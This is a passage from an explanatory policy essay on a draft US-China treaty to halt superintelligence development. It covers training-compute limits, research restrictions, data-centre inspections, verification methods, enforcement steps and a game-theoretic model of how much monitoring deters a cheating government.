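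The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty would limit the chips, large training runs and new research needed to build one. Anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

### Who would run the treaty

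The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. New decisions would need both governments' agreement, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections. In an emergency the technical body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

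The drafters give America and China this much power because a pause couldn't last without them. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only America and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries would have a reason to join, because the treaty would normally bar sales of AI chips to non-members.

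Under these rules, Kenya's government could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could amend the treaty without Kenya's vote. A treaty between governments is already a poor substitute for a world vote, and this one would leave the United States and China in charge of a risk to everybody. The two governments probably wouldn't sign anything that gave them less control.

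Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Limits on training

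Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Medium-sized training | Above 10²² operations, up to the bans | Inspectors must approve it first and can monitor it |
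| Small training runs | Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More power than 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored building |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to break the ban by accident. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so annual inspections there would be too infrequent to be useful.

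The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025. Training it took about three times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running models like this, but couldn't train another one. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

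The director-general could allow training runs above the limit for medical technology, self-driving cars, safety evaluations and anything else "deemed safe", unless the United States or China objected. These exceptions are sensible, since a model that reads X-rays is unlikely to take over the world. But they could become a loophole, because a lab that wanted to resume frontier training would have an incentive to call it safety research.

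### Limits on research

The drafters would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. On past trends, the number needed falls to about a third each year, so after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would now take about 81 times as many. If research continued at that pace, the ban would soon permit models far more capable than today's, and people could eventually train dangerous ones on ordinary computers.

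The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that banning AI research was "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some kinds of research. He was less confident about verification, which he called one of the plan's weak points. A government can count chips, but a new training method may be a few lines of code, or something an engineer remembers.

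### From the treaty to national law

A treaty binds states, so each member would have to write these limits into its own law. American companies had to obey the chemical weapons treaty because Congress passed a law to implement it in 1998. Under the draft, each country would also create or empower an agency to explain the research rules to scientists and punish people who broke them. The Sanders–Casar bill would work in the opposite order, starting with an American ban.

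At this stage a company's consent is unnecessary. Governments would sign the treaty, and OpenAI would be bound by the resulting law, just as chemical companies are bound by the ban on nerve gas. It could still lobby against ratification, sue, or try to weaken the details. The draft leaves many technical definitions to later annexes, including what counts as an AI chip. Officials would need engineers' advice to write these definitions, and they should take it in public.

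An American company could raise at least two constitutional objections. It could claim compensation for seized chips, though the draft treaty mostly avoids this by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work. It could also challenge the restrictions on research, which are more vulnerable because publishing a scientific idea is a form of speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

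Making frontier research a crime might stop most of it without any inspections. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies better to companies and individuals than to governments, which can protect their own scientists from prosecution.

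A footnote in the draft treaty suggests that governments might treat deliberately building superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This recalls the argument over Nuremberg-style trials for lab staff, except that under the treaty engineers would know in advance what was illegal.

### Inside a company's data centre

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start on the first day at every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips. These sites are hard to hide, because each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Inspectors would first watch the exits to stop anyone removing hardware, then install cameras and seals. The company would give its government a list of every chip for an international register. After that, nobody could move a chip without giving two weeks' notice and getting approval.

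Sites with more than 1,000 chips would follow by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Companies with small clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty gives governments 120 days to gather every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but the drafters' timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, so governments would need more time or a higher limit.

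Inspectors would stay after the count, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. The company would have to declare what it was using its chips for, and inspectors would check the declaration against other evidence, such as power use and network traffic. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the company would have to switch those chips off. Some private businesses already operate under constant inspection. The American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site.

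For a medium-sized training run, the company would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors couldn't take any data away, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The state can compel all this, but doing it well requires help from people who know the systems. Inspectors would need:

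- sales records from chip makers, to find out who bought hardware before the treaty
- the company's logs and code, to check what its chips have been doing
- engineers who can explain whether a training method is new
- staff who will speak up if the records are false

Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. These statements would be easy to collect and would hardly deter a determined liar, but a company could not file a false report unless several people lied. He also considers placing full-time inspectors inside the labs, as at nuclear plants, and using AI to review all the code a lab writes. To protect trade secrets, the AI could report only suspected violations.

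Company staff matter most to a pause as potential whistleblowers. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped employees from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewarding them. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Campaigners who expect to rely on a treaty therefore have a reason to maintain good relations with lab engineers, even if they never negotiate with executives.

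### What inspectors could check today

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to check where AI chips are and what they are doing. They assumed a hard case, in which a government spends billions of dollars on cheating. Most of the methods they considered needed years of development, but they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. For example, chips don't need to report their own location if inspectors can enter the data centre.

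| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, cameras and a chip register | Declared chips are still in place | Could start now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects | Could start now |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Usable now, but poor at finding small sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can't easily join a large training run | Needs modest changes to existing equipment |
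| Repeating a sample of the declared work | The company told the truth about it | Needs a computing site that both governments trust |
| Chips that report their location or use | Compliance without constant visits | Needs years of work on security |
| AI review of research code | Banned research in declared labs | Similar tools exist, but need adapting |

Limiting the speed of connections between chips looks especially promising. Chips exchange much more data when training a large model than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast links within small groups of chips and only slow links between groups. The company could then keep serving customers, but large-scale training would be very inefficient. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft would ban research on them.

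Secure chips would make inspections less intrusive, but their development has been slow. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design a tamper-proof device to attach to existing chips in one to two years and install it in about another year. A year later, Scher and his fellow drafters knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. Governments that wanted a treaty soon would have to rely on people and cameras instead.

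Inspectors are most likely to miss a small secret data centre, especially if a government is protecting it. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to build a frontier model would eventually need far more chips, and inspectors would be watching most large clusters for unfamiliar methods.

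That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the research. At present a secret project needs scarce experts as well as chips, and colleagues may notice that the experts are gone, or the experts may decide to talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need few people beyond those who keep the chips running. The draft treaty assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so companies could safely keep using them. That assumption no longer looks reliable, because AI has begun to help build its successors. A treaty written now would probably need to control how companies use their best existing models, which the drafters admit would be more intrusive.

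### When a government breaks the rules

The draft provides for increasingly severe responses to a suspected violation:

1. A member asks the suspected country for an explanation, which it must give within five days.
2. The Council can order a "challenge inspection", and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
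4. Members can freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force.

These steps would work best against a country that isn't on the Council. A challenge inspection requires the agreement of every Council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors can demand access at short notice and the host has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power. The draft's rule is weaker where suspicion would be greatest, so each superpower would have to rely on its own spies and on the permanent monitoring that the other had already accepted.

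As an exception, a country could use force without the Council's permission. It would need credible evidence, and would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians and state publicly what would make it stop. It couldn't annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for overthrowing a government. The Council would review the action, and other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

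Governments have already used force against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The drafters cite these attacks to show that states are willing to act, but say that precedent doesn't prove a measure will work. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and it's hard to believe that a promise in a treaty would stop China from retaliating.

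The legal basis for such attacks is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Supporters would have to argue that waiting for a superintelligence to attack would be suicidal, and many governments would see that argument as an excuse to bomb other countries' computers.

A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice if it thought its supreme interests were in danger. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A small country might comply under pressure, but a superpower that had decided to race to develop AI probably wouldn't.

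### How much time a violation leaves

A government has to discover cheating early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rival countries would have and how much monitoring they would need. The model starts with a leader and a follower six months behind.

In the model, the follower improves by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's. At first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

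Now suppose both countries agree to pause but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the follower begins to cheat a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months because it has more chips. If it begins after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader's visible advantage hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

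Each country then has to decide whether cheating is worth the risk. Gan gives them these illustrative scores:

- 3.2 for cheating successfully
- 2.5 for a pause that both keep
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for pausing while the other country advances

The payoffs rank in the same order as in the earlier example of two companies. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0. A country therefore does better by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. At that chance, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

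If *m* is the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would produce, and *w* is the number of months available, the chance of catching the cheat is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *m* has to be at least 0.383 divided by *w*, so halving the available time doubles the required discovery rate.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's numbers, the most they would pay for is monitoring that yields 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond. In the main example, once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, cheating becomes too quick to leave them that much time.

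| Situation | Follower's time to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the first row | Worth the cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 1.0 | Yes |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.4 | Yes |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.7 | Yes |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 2.1 | No |
| Start, follower has the leader's compute | 4.4 months | 2.7 | No |

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader. Gan also assumes that the follower relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as at the start of the main example. Neither country would agree to pay that much. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

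Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. Nobody knows how much a government would give up for a pause, and the scores determine when pausing stops being worthwhile. The main example assumes that every discovery is correct, that everybody learns of it, and that the other country can respond at once. If a response took two months to organise, the pause would hold for 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, but in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final stage of AI development first.

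Some of the model's assumptions probably make a pause look easier than it would be. The model counts only the financial cost of monitoring, but governments also fear what foreign inspectors might learn about their military systems. A 32% chance of being caught is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that tried it anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting this to one in ten would take about six times as much monitoring, well beyond what Gan's two countries would accept. Deterring a calculating government isn't enough for anyone who thinks that a single success could kill everyone.

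The draft treaty would slow the fall in catch-up time that Gan describes, because the Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year and the research rules would prevent better designs. If computing power stopped growing altogether, the follower would need more than 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. But the treaty might also speed up the fall, because it would normally approve chip sales between members, whereas the United States now restricts what China can buy. If those sales brought China's computing power closer to America's, each government would have less time to react to the other. Negotiators who offered chips as a reward for joining would also need to pay for more inspections.

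Gan also finds that halving the cost of monitoring would extend a pause to almost 32 months. A pause could last 25.5 months if both countries did the same amount of safety research and let each other check it, which would make the pause more valuable to both. Both figures are well short of the five years in Plan A, a proposal by the research group AI Futures Project, and the decades that the drafters think might be necessary. Pauses that long would need cheaper monitoring, slower chip growth or a much stronger wish to avoid a race.

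### The case against relying on a treaty

Sceptics point out that international law has no police force. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Moscow on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating. Defenders of a pause can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept down the number of nuclear powers. But the drafters say that one violation could be enough to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, so a pause would need a better compliance record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

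They suggest some stronger safeguards, which they left out of the main text. The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's large clusters, or require chips to have regular approval from several countries to keep working. A country that quit would then automatically lose the use of its chips. Military planners on both sides would strongly object to these mechanisms, which would also attract hackers.

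Another objection is that the chips are already too widely scattered. The drafters estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China, and inspectors would never find them all. But most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, and they usually last only a few years. New ones come from very few suppliers. In his 2025 talk, Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. If inspectors could control the supply of new chips, a hidden stockpile would gradually become less useful. Every year of delay adds more chips for inspectors to find, which is a good argument for starting soon.

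The draft doesn't rely on trust between Washington and Beijing, which Amodei and many others doubt is sufficient. Each government would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites on much the same basis. Their task was easier, because missiles are large and have no civilian use, while a data centre can switch from customer service to training without looking different from outside.

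A treaty also requires willing governments, and the drafters conceded that in mid-2025 neither America nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. The money at stake is another obstacle. Scher noted in his talk that CFCs were a roughly $10 billion business when governments agreed to phase them out, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Comparing annual sales with a company's market value exaggerates the difference, but AI is plainly the much larger industry.

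Finally, a government could misuse a system for tracking chips and watching scientists. Scher's 2026 paper warns that some of its methods could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The drafters reply that the alternative is worse, because the people who controlled a superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten at one company, might rule permanently. That argument is persuasive only if a superintelligence is likely and somebody could control it. Independent courts and narrow powers would reduce the danger of misuse in democracies, but they would do little for a Chinese researcher, for whom the offer of asylum may be the treaty's most valuable clause.

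### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. That same month, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a global scheme to control AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in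 the written statements released afterwards.

The drafters expected a treaty to arrive in stages and sketched one possible route, which begins with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders and early work on verification. The two governments then set up secure channels, tell each other about large data centres and give notice of major training runs before they negotiate limits. So far, Washington and Beijing have a channel for incidents and some of the language for a declaration, but neither has given the other a list of its chips.
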